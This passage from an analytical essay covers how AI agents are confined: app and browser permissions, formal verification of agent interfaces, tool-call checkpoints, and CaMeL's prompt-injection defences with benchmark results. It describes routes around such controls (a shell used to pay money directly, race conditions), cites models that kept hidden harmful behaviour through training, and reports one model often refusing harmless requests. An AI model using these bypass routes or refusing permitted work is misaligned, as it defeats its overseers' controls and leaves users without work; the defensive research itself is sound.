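Mobile apps offer a partial test of whether narrow interfaces can keep their market. Apps compete for users, and an Android app needs permission to read contacts or use the camera, much as an agent needs permission to use a tool.

Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), tracked 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, covering at least three years for each app. They counted 857 added permissions and 183 deleted ones, a net gain of almost three per app. Changes to Android itself caused fewer than 3% of either. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android labels "dangerous", a class that covers personal data and sensitive phone functions. Taylor and Martinovic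 (2016) found the same trend in a much larger sample. They took quarterly snapshots of Google's app store over a year and found that 13.8% of updated apps, about 30,000, requested additional dangerous permissions every three months.

So apps did widen, as critics of confinement would predict, but it is less clear that customers' preferences drove this. Wei and colleagues found that 44.8% of the apps ended up with permissions they never used, which can't have made them more useful to anyone. They suspect confusion and carelessness, and at worst greed or malice. New versions often requested access to the internet and to the phone's identity and status, both of which embedded advertising needs, so part of the pressure came from the advertisers who paid for the apps rather than from users.

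The difference between apps that manufacturers pre-install on phones and apps that users had to choose fits the competitive explanation better. About 63% of the pre-installed apps never changed their permissions, against 16% of the others. But the pre-installed apps started with more powerful permissions, and Wei and colleagues selected the others from popular free apps with long histories, which gave those apps more time to change. The study also did not measure whether an app gained users by asking for more permissions.

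Until Google changed the system in 2015, Android users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions before installing it. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015) explained to developers that, from Android 6.0, apps would ask for sensitive permissions while running, and users could refuse a permission or withdraw it later. Android 10 also let users allow access only while they are using the app (Android Open Source Project, *Runtime permissions*).

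This gave users more control, but it also removed an obstacle to widening. Previously, an update with new permissions had to wait until the user accepted them. Lake told developers that such updates would no longer be blocked, and that the app could ask for a permission when it needed it. Google presented this as a benefit because it made apps easier to install and update. But the old system had one advantage for a certificate, because it held back every widening until someone looked at it.

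The clearest narrowing came three years later, when Google announced that its store would limit which apps could ask to read text messages and call records, reasoning that users grant such permissions with particular uses in mind. 9to5Google's *Google removing Play Store apps that violate SMS, Call Log permission rules* describes the programme behind the rule, Project Strobe, as a response to a privacy bug in Google's social network, Google+. Normally, only the app a user had chosen as the default for messages or calls could request the data, and Google began removing apps that broke the rule. In 2019, Google announced guidance for each permission that apps request while running, and said that its own apps would have to meet the same standard (Android Developers Blog, 2019).

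TechRadar's *Google clamps down on Android app access to personal data* credits Google's rule for the fact that 98% of Android apps don't request access to messages and call data. It gives no earlier figure, and many apps never had any use for text messages, so we can't tell how much access the rule removed. Still, it seems that a platform owner could withdraw a permission from thousands of competing firms at once, so that none had to fear a rival in the same store would keep it.

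### Browsers and their extensions

Browsers went through a similar change. Older browsers displayed web pages in a process with all the user's permissions, so a flaw in the code that drew an image could expose all the user's files. When Google released Chrome in 2008, it put that code into a restricted process, which could get files and other resources only through another part of the browser. Other major browsers adopted similar designs over the following decade. Users gave up almost nothing, because websites worked as before. As with Claude Code's sandbox, they also got a benefit they could see, since a page could now crash without crashing the whole browser.

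Extensions, the small programs that users add to a browser, were harder to narrow because broad access was often what made them useful. In 2017, Firefox dropped an old extension system that gave extensions deep access to the browser, and many stopped working. In 2018, Google let Chrome users limit an extension to chosen sites or to when they click on it. Google's later rules, Manifest V3, prohibit extensions from running code fetched from an outside server after review. An equivalent rule for agents would have blocked the shop's order tool, whose supplier changed its code without changing its name.

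Manifest V3 also took away most extensions' ability to examine and block each network request as it happens. Ad blocker developers objected that this would weaken their products and noted that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Firefox kept that ability, but Chrome remained the most widely used browser. This suggests that a platform can narrow access without losing its market, at least when it is already dominant and most of its users don't notice. The change also shows that a platform owner may narrow access for reasons other than safety.

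### Who could do this for agents

Agent platforms already have technical controls like Google's, but they lack a common gatekeeper. Operating systems can confine an agent's process, and policy systems such as AWS's can block its tool calls. However, nobody can use MCP to withdraw a dangerous tool from every agent at once. A vendor can remove a tool from its own catalogue, but customers can often connect the same MCP server themselves or move to another vendor.

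The nearest equivalent may be the firms that hold the data agents need. Under Project Strobe, Google also required certain apps that use Gmail data to accept new rules and undergo security assessments. An agent that reads Gmail the same way would presumably face similar requirements. Banks that have blocked outside agents from customer accounts use the same kind of power. These firms have a reason to be careful because they bear some of the damage when access goes wrong. They may also want to keep customers for their own agents, so a fair test is whether they apply the restriction to themselves, as Google promised to do on Android.

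Critics of confinement reasonably object that, in the platform histories, the owners who narrowed access weren't selling it. If Google stopped a torch app from reading text messages, the app's developer might lose money, while Google lost little and gained some trust after a scandal. A company that sells agents is both the platform owner and the developer. When it removes the browser or the link to a customer's email, it removes part of what the customer pays for, and a rival can offer the same access the next day.

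Claude Code is a partial exception, since Anthropic sells the agent for its capabilities but still built a sandbox for it. Most programming work doesn't require files outside the project or connections to unknown servers, so Anthropic could restrict both, and doing so let the agent work with fewer interruptions. An assistant that manages someone's correspondence can't be restricted in the same way, because access to the mailbox is both the main risk and the reason for buying the product. Commercial pressure may therefore favour tight boundaries around the computers where agents run code, even as it pushes vendors to connect the same agents to more of their customers' accounts.

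## The case for proving the interface safe instead of the model

Claude Code's sandbox enforces its limits whatever commands the language model produces. Some researchers want certification to work the same way, by proving that the ordinary software around a model never carries out a forbidden action, without proving anything about the model itself. Moon and Varshney, who call this containment verification, argue that methods aimed at the model always depend on some property of it that nobody can formally verify. They cite experiments in which models with hidden harmful behaviour kept it through standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning didn't reflect how it reached its answer. Protocols for controlling a hostile model have made attacks succeed less often, but some still succeed.

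The proposal to prove the interface safe instead of the model follows older engineering practice. When a nuclear reactor loses active control, gravity drops its control rods. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, regardless of what made the pressure rise. Neither device depends on the rest of the plant working properly.

### Modelling the world, or only the interface

Containment verification belongs to a wider research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues defined in 2024. They define a guarantee as having three parts, which are a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. For the refund agent, the specification might be that no customer receives more than £50 for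 an order. The world model would have to describe what the payment provider does with each request.

Without a world model, the shop can verify only how its software's outputs depend on its inputs. It could prove that the software requests at most £50 per order, but not that the customer receives at most £50, because the provider might pay twice. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for a world model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the refund agent takes 60,000 actions a year and ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole year with probability at least 94%. If ε is one in 100,000, the minimum probability drops to 55%.

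People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and verifying safety for all of them. Containment verification treats the AI model the same way. It also shrinks the world model to little more than the software's own state and the effects that leave it. This makes a proof feasible, but the guarantee no longer covers most of what happens after an effect leaves the software.

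### How the proof works

Moon and Varshney write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI as an oracle, a procedure with no code inside it. The verifier knows only what type of value the oracle returns, so it has to consider every value of that type. For the refund agent, the type could be

Action = ReadOrder(order) | DraftReply(order, text) | Refund(order, amount).

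The oracle can't return "empty the firm's bank account" because no value of this type means that. It can return a refund of £5,000, so the proof has to show that the software handles such a request safely. The proof of the refund ceiling used the same "every action" condition.

The software responds to each action with a boundary event, which represents an effect on the outside world, such as a payment of £30. If the software refuses an action, the event is "no effect". The safety policy is a condition

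Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state *s* before the action, the action *a*, the event *e* and the state *s′* afterwards. For the shop, Π would require that any payment *m* is not negative, that it brings the order's total to at most £50, and that *s′* records the new total.

The proof uses two descriptions of the software. The abstract machine *M* is simple, and for the shop it stores a single number per order. The concrete machine *I* is closer to the real program and might store a table of individual payments. Both machines accept the same set of actions *A*. In both, every action has at least one possible next step from every state, because a refusal counts as a step.

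The first assumption of the theorem is that the abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions. For all *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … in *A*, and every run of *M* on those actions,

Π_M(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) holds for every i ≥ 0.

Dafny proves this by induction. It checks that the starting state is good and that no action can lead from a good state to a bad one.

The other assumption is that the concrete machine refines the abstract one, meaning that everything *I* does corresponds to something *M* could have done. To state this, the proof needs a relation *R* between the states of the two machines and a relation *Q* between their events. In the shop, two states are related if the payments in the table add up to the number stored for each order. An abstract payment of £30 is related to a request for 3,000 pence. Refinement then has three conditions:

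1. The machines start in related states: (s_M⁰, s_I⁰) ∈ R.
2. Suppose *s_M* and *s_I* are related, and the concrete machine responds to action *a* with event *e_I* and moves to *s_I′*. Then the abstract machine can respond to the same action with some event *e_M* and move to some state *s_M′*, such that (s_M′, s_I′) ∈ R and (e_M, e_I) ∈ Q.
3. For every such pair of steps, abstract safety implies concrete safety: Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) ⇒ Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

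If a programmer sent the amount in the wrong unit, the abstract machine would have no matching step, and Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem states that, under these two assumptions, every run of the concrete machine satisfies

Π_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) for every i ≥ 0,

whatever AI chooses the actions. The argument is short. Take any run of the concrete machine. The two machines start in related states, and each concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action, so there is an abstract run on exactly the same sequence of actions. That run is safe, because the abstract machine is safe for every sequence. Each of its steps satisfies Π_M, so each matching concrete step satisfies Π_I.

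Like the refund ceiling, this argument does not depend on how the model chooses its actions, so Moon and Varshney can claim that the proof applies whether the AI is narrow or superintelligent, aligned or adversarial.

### What has to be true of the real system

The theorem is about the concrete machine's events, while the shop cares about money and data. Moon and Varshney connect the two with a corollary. If every external effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the concrete machine, then all those effects obey Π_I. This condition is called effect exclusivity. Dafny can't check it, so engineers have to make it true by removing every route to the outside world that bypasses the machine.

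Moon and Varshney list many such routes, including direct calls to Python functions, libraries written in other languages, leftover access to files or the network, and flaws in the operating system or hardware. They recommend putting a sandbox underneath the verified software to limit the damage if one of these routes is open.

The concrete machine is a mathematical model of the program. It doesn't represent timing or concurrency, and no proof connects it to the running Python code at that level. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the refund agent, and both handle an order that already has £30 refunded. Each copy reads the total, finds that another £20 would bring it to exactly £50, and pays. The customer has now received £70. A correct proof about a machine that handles one action at a time would not rule this out. The shop could prevent it by locking the order during each refund, but someone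 has to notice that the lock is needed.

Someone also has to trust the policy, the relations *R* and *Q*, Dafny and its compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the model's output into a typed action. They don't have to trust the model, its training or its prompts. This is a gain because people can inspect a few hundred lines of ordinary code in a way they can't yet inspect a language model.

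### The test on PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph whose nodes do the work, and a loop moves from one node to the next according to the action each node returns. They verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

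Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. This saves much expert labour, but a model that has seen the program may write a specification that merely redescribes what the program does, so that the proof succeeds and guarantees nothing useful. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the program from the step that wrote the safety property. They also checked that each specification was valid Dafny, and that verification failed both when they replaced the proof with an almost empty one and when a language model planted a plausible mistake in the proof.

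They ran the system four times in all, on two workflows, one that read files and one that looked up documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, while each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). So most of the effort went into producing the specification and proof rather than checking them.

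They also compiled the verified code to Python and fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled program recorded only permitted events. This test did not prove the compilation correct, but it would have exposed a gross error.

One specification in the experiment passed every check even though one of its safety conditions had no effect. The document workflow was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, and it recorded the ones it read in a field called "docs_read". The template for writing safety properties had fields for file reads and tool calls, but not for "docs_read". In a comparison where the language model could see the program, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field unchanged throughout. The record of tool calls was therefore always empty, so the condition "every recorded tool call is on the list" was always true and nothing in the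 specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

Hiding the program from the language model helped here, because the model then used the tool-call field to stand for documents, and the condition did restrict them. But the three checks didn't distinguish the useful specification from the empty one, because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one state the system can reach.

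The refund agent could have the same problem. A proof that "every email the agent sends stays inside the firm" would be valid for an agent that sends only chat messages, because it sends no emails. The certificate could reassure a buyer even though this condition blocks nothing the agent can do. Asking the vendor for an example of an action that each condition blocks would help the buyer notice this.

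### What happens when the shop adds a shell

Moon and Varshney write that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the framework's author made the interface. A short list of typed actions gives a strong guarantee. If the list includes a shell, or an "eval" command that runs any text as program code, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the shell or command.

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to produce spreadsheets of returned goods, and someone adds a shell so it can. The action type now has a fourth entry, RunCommand(text), and the shop has to decide how the policy should handle it.

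If the policy permits every command, the refund ceiling no longer limits what the agent can pay. The agent can write a command that uses a password stored on the machine to contact the payment provider directly and pay £5,000. The verified software records only that it ran a command. The proof that every refund through the refund tool stays below the ceiling is still correct, but the agent can move money without that tool.

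If the policy permits only one fixed command that creates the spreadsheet, the proven limit on what the agent can do still holds. But the shop has added another narrow tool, and the agent can't use it for next week's unexpected request. People usually want a shell so that the agent can handle such requests.

The shop could also run the shell in a sandbox that has no network access and no payment password, and this may well be the best choice. The ceiling then depends on both the proof and the sandbox, which is usually only audited. A certificate that mentioned only the proof would leave out the sandbox, which is the weaker of the two.

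The PocketFlow proof shows how easily someone could overlook such a change. Its theorem holds for any list of permitted tools, because the list is a setting and not part of the proof. If an engineer added a shell to the list, nothing new would need to be proved in Dafny, and the agent would still call only listed tools. But it could use the shell to open a file outside the workspace, and the software would record a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden read. All three conditions would still hold for the record, even though the restriction on reading files would no longer stop the agent from reading forbidden ones.

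Moon and Varshney expect even modest additions to an interface to require correspondingly more proof cases, because the proof has to cover each type of action. They have demonstrated the method for four types, and they describe interfaces with dozens of types and more complicated logic as its real engineering test. Tools can also interact, which is a separate difficulty from the number of tools.

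Proponents of containment verification see one advantage in relying on the interface, which is that outsiders can read and dispute a list of allowed actions more easily than the effects of training. But the vendor chooses that list, and its customers are asking for more tools. Containment verification removes the need to trust the model, but its guarantee then depends on the part of the product that commercial pressure is most likely to change.

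### Blocking a shell or watching what it does

Two other verified systems deal with general-purpose tools in opposite ways. Both use Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all the data needed to decide is available. Requirements can refer to the past, for example that the agent must have looked up a booking before cancelling it. The checkpoint also records a payment as pending before sending it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use payment while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

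Sankar and colleagues proved that this decision procedure agrees with a separate logical definition of the policy. In simulated customer-service work with five language models, agents without the checkpoint made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, while agents with it made none. The guarantee again assumes that every relevant call goes through the checkpoint and that the data it receives is accurate.

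The system blocks tools whose effects it can't model, including general shell commands. This keeps the guarantee intact, but an agent that needs a shell can't do its job. In a separate set of prompt-injection tests, 13% of the calls the system stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't model.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use a shell and judges each command by what it does. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It watches the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Tether then checks these actions against a policy written in Lean before making the changes permanent and sending the network requests. If any action violates the policy, Tether discards the changes.

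This lets the policy follow data across several commands. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report to an outside site. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report file and tries the same upload command again. Tether marks the file as sensitive after the copy, so it blocks the second upload even though the command is identical. A check that looked only at the command's text would have to allow both uploads or block both.

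Operating-system requests don't reveal exactly which bytes a program used, so Tether cautiously assumes that if a program reads one file and later writes another, data moved between them. In tests on two sets of programming tasks, it blocked every attack within its scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. This is good evidence that a useful guarantee is sometimes possible even with a shell.

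The guarantee depends on more software, though, because it assumes that the operating system's core, the monitoring layer, the disposable file system, the network filter and the translation into simpler actions all work correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with automatically generated inputs but didn't prove it correct, and they exclude attacks that break out of the sandbox. Tether also can't trace in detail what happens inside a database or a background program, although it can detect and block attempts to use one.

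For the refund agent, a system like this could refuse every shell command that contacts the payment provider, so all refunds would again have to go through the refund tool, which enforces the ceiling. The shop would need a new argument for its certificate, because the old proof didn't cover shells or network filters. If the order records were in a database, the agent would probably have to keep using the order tool to read them.

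### Tools, words and missing rules

Even if every call goes through a verified checkpoint, an outside tool may not behave as the policy's writers assumed. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another system with a verified Lean core, lists the behaviour of external tools among the things users must trust. A checkpoint on the shop's side wouldn't detect that the order tool's supplier had started copying lookups, because the agent's call would be the same as before. According to *Agenra*, the software can verify that a reviewer approved an action and that the agent hasn't used the approval before, but not that the reviewer was right.

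The proof also doesn't cover the content of messages, since the text in DraftReply(order, text) can be anything. The shop could block replies that contain a postcode, since code can recognise the format, but it would be much harder to block "she lives above the bakery opposite the station". Moon and Varshney suggest combining their method with statistical limits on how often a model's text breaks a rule, but nobody has yet written the formal argument joining the two.

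The policy can also omit something that matters. Sankar and colleagues turned the benchmark's written instructions for agents into 45 formal rules covering 43 tools, but included only instructions that a check on tool calls could enforce. They then had a language model compare the agents' calls with the full written instructions, and it flagged 9.7% of conversations without the checkpoint and 5.6% with it. These figures are rough because the judging model makes mistakes and was also one of the models under test. Still, the checkpoint let through no call that broke a formal rule, so if even half of the remaining flags were correct, agents broke written instructions that the rules didn't capture in nearly 3% of conversations.

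People who work on AI security seem to regard proofs of this kind as important but not especially cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. Formal verification ranked ninth for importance, behind permission systems for agents in third place, and was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. (Some of the authors work for companies that sell security audits or tools for overseeing agents, which the agenda discloses.) *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, describes verification that covers the full range of agents' security needs as still largely an open challenge.

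Gekker and colleagues argue that partial proofs are worth having because each one can remove a whole class of flaws, and that AI-written code may make them much cheaper. One of their proposed projects is a verified limit on how much data an agent can send to outside networks, which is similar to the limit of a few bits per order that the shop could honestly certify for its refund channel. They add that verification must leave room for productive use, since organisations will deploy agents widely anyway. A proof is therefore worth paying for only if the shop's agent can still handle most customer requests with three tools.

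## What confinement costs in completed tasks

A narrow interface can make the shop less productive in three ways. Some tasks become impossible, such as telling a customer where her parcel is when the agent has no parcel tracker. Other tasks fail because the software refuses a harmless action. Employees also spend time writing rules and answering requests for approval. Most experiments measure only the share of tasks an agent completes, which doesn't separate impossible tasks from wrongly refused ones and leaves out the employees' time.

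### Removing tools or checking calls

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated tools while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Its 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. Researchers run them with and without a defence to measure what it prevents and how it affects the number of tasks completed.

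*The Same Zero* (2026) compared several defences on the banking tasks, using the same model and 576 attacked runs for each defence. With no defence, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks and attackers succeeded in 4.3% of runs. AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the agent to tools selected in advance for each task, stopped every attack, but completion fell to 25.0%. A gate that kept all the tools and checked each call let through 0.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 79.7% of tasks. Choosing the filter over the gate would prevent three more attacks in 576 runs but lose more than half of the completed work.

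Presumably the filter often removed a tool that the task needed. A shop that designs three tools for refunds should do better than a filter that picks tools for each request, but only when customers are asking for refunds.

How much work an agent loses when its calls are checked depends heavily on how good the check is. *CT0* (2026) tested two AI guards on 32 harmless AgentDojo tasks, of which an unguarded agent completed 23. The agent completed 13 with the first guard and 22 with the second. The second guard also stopped more attacks, letting through 2 of 64 instead of 4, so most of the work lost under the first guard did not improve safety. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), enforced permission limits lowered AgentDojo completion by 8.6 percentage points for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 6.9-point drop from the banking gate.

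### CaMeL and the cost of planning ahead

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It lets the agent keep its tools but restricts what incoming data can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system built on CaMeL, explains the original design. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks written policies before each call. If an email contains the words "send the customer list to this address", those words may end up in a summary but can't add a step to the program.

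The drawback is that CaMeL's planning model writes the program before seeing any of the data. If a customer writes, "Please do whatever you did about my last order," an ordinary agent would look up the order and then decide what to do, but CaMeL's planning model has to foresee every possibility and write a branch for each.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how CaMeL affects task completion with five models. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator, which hardly changed how many tasks the undefended agents completed. They also used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. They ran CaMeL without policies, so their results show the effect of planning ahead, not of refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed without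 CaMeL and with CaMeL on each agent.

| Model | AgentDojo, divided among agents | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 → 73.2 | 87.5 → 82.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 → 53.6 | 88.4 → 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 → 38.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 → 42.3 | 75.9 → 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 → 13.4 | 64.3 → 20.5 |

GPT-5.5 lost much less than GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks. Claude Fable 5's AgentDojo results are harder to interpret, since it often refused harmless requests, perhaps because they resembled an attack. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 41 without CaMeL and 38 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But on AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 lost 21 points, more than GPT-4.1 did.

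Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some, it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result. In others, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without accounting for the substitution.

CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since adaptive attacks have broken every leading model in large-scale tests. But a buyer who relied on this benchmark would see CaMeL lower GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 points with no visible gain in protection, and would probably choose the agent without CaMeL.

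### When the policies are switched on

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how many more tasks CaMeL fails when its policies are on. They ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but TypeGuard, a similar system, showed the same pattern on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. It completed 15 of 21 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

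Some of the banking tasks require the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The policy blocks these payments because the recipient and the amount come from untrusted text. Better software couldn't avoid these refusals, because a rule based only on where the text came from can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. TypeGuard's developers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm.

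Garby and colleagues built a successor, RANDORI, which recovers some of these tasks through "endorsement", in which the planning model can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a particular use before the agent sees any outside data. RANDORI also tests its program on invented data first, so it can correct errors without sending a real payment twice. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs, about as many as CaMeL without policies. With Qwen3.7-plus it also completed 36, but only 30 when endorsement was off.

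Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsement let the agent act on the file, as the task required, and so also let it act on the attacker's instructions.

Endorsement weakens safety less when the endorsed value comes from a short list. If the agent may take only one of eight categories from an email, an attacker who controls the email has at most three bits of influence over what follows. The refund ceiling similarly limits the money at risk, so the shop can let a customer's message influence the refund amount. A tight limit on harm can thus make it reasonable to accept requests that a stricter rule about data would refuse.

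Other 2026 systems reportedly lose less work than CaMeL. In the tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent, an older permission system, each completed 59. CaMeL was the only one of the three to stop all 629 attacks. *Kairos* (2026), which holds back an agent's outside effects at the system boundary, reports 51.7% completion of harmless tasks, against 53.3% with no defence. CaMeL completed fewer than half in the same tests. But when attackers were active, Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks, against 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued after one held action kept 90% of their completion rate, compared with 62% after two or more.

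CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks ranges from about 13% to over 70%, depending on the model, the policies and who ran the test. The lowest figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which completed only 27.8% of the tasks even without CaMeL. The 30% in the SecureClaw comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who ran CaMeL through an adapter. Small set-up details can also matter a great deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, had to add a description of what each tool returns before CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks.

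### Screens, command lines and lists of tools

The CaMeL experiments do not change the agent's tools, but a vendor under commercial pressure usually adds tools, and may eventually add a browser or control of a whole computer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the main reason for the largest of these steps: many important programs have no complete programming interface. If the shop's courier offers only a website, the agent needs a browser to track a parcel.

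Policies on what an agent may do are difficult to write when the agent works through a screen, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A call to the refund tool always means a refund, but the effect of a click at a given point on the screen depends on which window is open.

Where a good programming interface exists, using the screen instead seems to make little difference to task completion. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same models the same operations as either direct function calls or buttons on a screen. They tested four kinds of task, including finding a way through a building and marking objects in a video. With the screen, the models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two kinds of task, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the other two. The tasks were not office work, but the design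 is unusually clean because only the form of the interface changed.

*OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on 343 tasks in 14 ordinary desktop applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen, at 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% through a command line, at 141 seconds per task. The comparison covers only tasks suited to both interfaces, so it excludes those that require the screen. It also provides little evidence about confinement, because a command line is as general-purpose as a screen.

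Adding specific tools to a screen agent often helps. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that most models became more accurate and needed fewer steps when they could call MCP tools as well as click. But an agent may ignore its tools or do worse with them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) notes that even strong models called the tools on only 36.3% of that benchmark's tasks, and cites another project's finding that adding tools carelessly can harm a screen agent's performance.

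More tools can also help with some tasks and not others. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on individual parts of web pages, such as menus and sliders. An interface with many browser tools beat the average of the other interfaces by 7.8% to 18.2%, and weaker models gained most. Part of that lead came from allowing agents more actions. On dragging tasks, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded 55% of the time with the browser tools and 63% with plain screen images.

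*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares agents given MCP tools with agents given a command line on one software task. Both groups failed equally often, in 3 of 19 runs each in the main experiment and 25 of 29 each in the repetitions. But when the researchers checked 21 runs with MCP tools attached, the agents had used only those tools in just six. The equal failure rates therefore don't measure how an agent restricted to MCP tools would perform. The other 15 runs also show that effect exclusivity can easily fail when other routes remain open.

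### The time people spend

Completion rates leave out the work of setting up and supervising a confined agent, such as writing the descriptions of tool outputs that CaMeL needs. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest job that a firm does once for a given set of tools, but the firm would have to update them whenever its suppliers changed those tools.

Approving agent actions takes time every day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands to run without a prompt.

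Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that, among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) than users who haven't adopted it. Developers who turn on auto mode may already have been delegating more work to the agent, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

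If the prompts explained the whole difference, they would have to take a fifth of the time spent on each pull request. In an eight-hour day that is 96 minutes, or nearly a minute for each of 100 prompts. This is far longer than it takes to click "yes", but it is possible if the agent often sits idle until someone comes back to the desk.

The 25% figure measures the benefit of fewer interruptions. It supports the claim that firms gain by removing approval steps, such as having the shop's employee read each draft, but it doesn't measure how much the shop would gain from adding tools such as a parcel tracker or a browser.

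### Where breadth pays

Broad access helps most when the agent needs a system that has no programming interface, or when it can't know the next step until it has seen the result of the last one, as in investigating an unusual complaint or debugging a program. It helps much less with routine work, such as refunds, where the steps and data sources are known. For routine work, a reasonable check on each call seems to lower the completion rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, and agents finish about as many tasks with structured tools as with a screen, probably in less time.

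Better models appear to lose fewer tasks when they have to plan ahead, although the evidence compares five models at a single point in time and Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit the pattern well. Better models also work better through broad interfaces. Agents that worked through a screen used to do far worse than those with purpose-built programming interfaces, but Aggarwal and Welleck cite earlier work in which that gap narrowed over successive generations of Claude. So vendors of narrow agents are losing their advantage in reliability, though they may keep one in speed.

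A better model can't complete a task that the interface doesn't allow. In the banking tests, CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 runs with each model it used. To complete the remaining tasks, a firm has to add a tool, trust another source of data or ask a person to approve the action. Asking a person takes time on every task, so a firm in a hurry will prefer to add the tool or trust the data, and either change can mean the certificate no longer covers the agent.

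## How agent interfaces have widened, and when they were narrowed

If firms in a hurry would rather add a tool than wait for a person, agents' tools should have become broader over time. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, is the largest attempt so far to measure this. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024, when MCP first appeared, and February 2026.

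### The tools people install

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added the servers listed in the Smithery registry. Stein used a language model to remove documentation and unrelated code from the 73,338 candidates, which left 19,388 servers with an average of about nine tools each.

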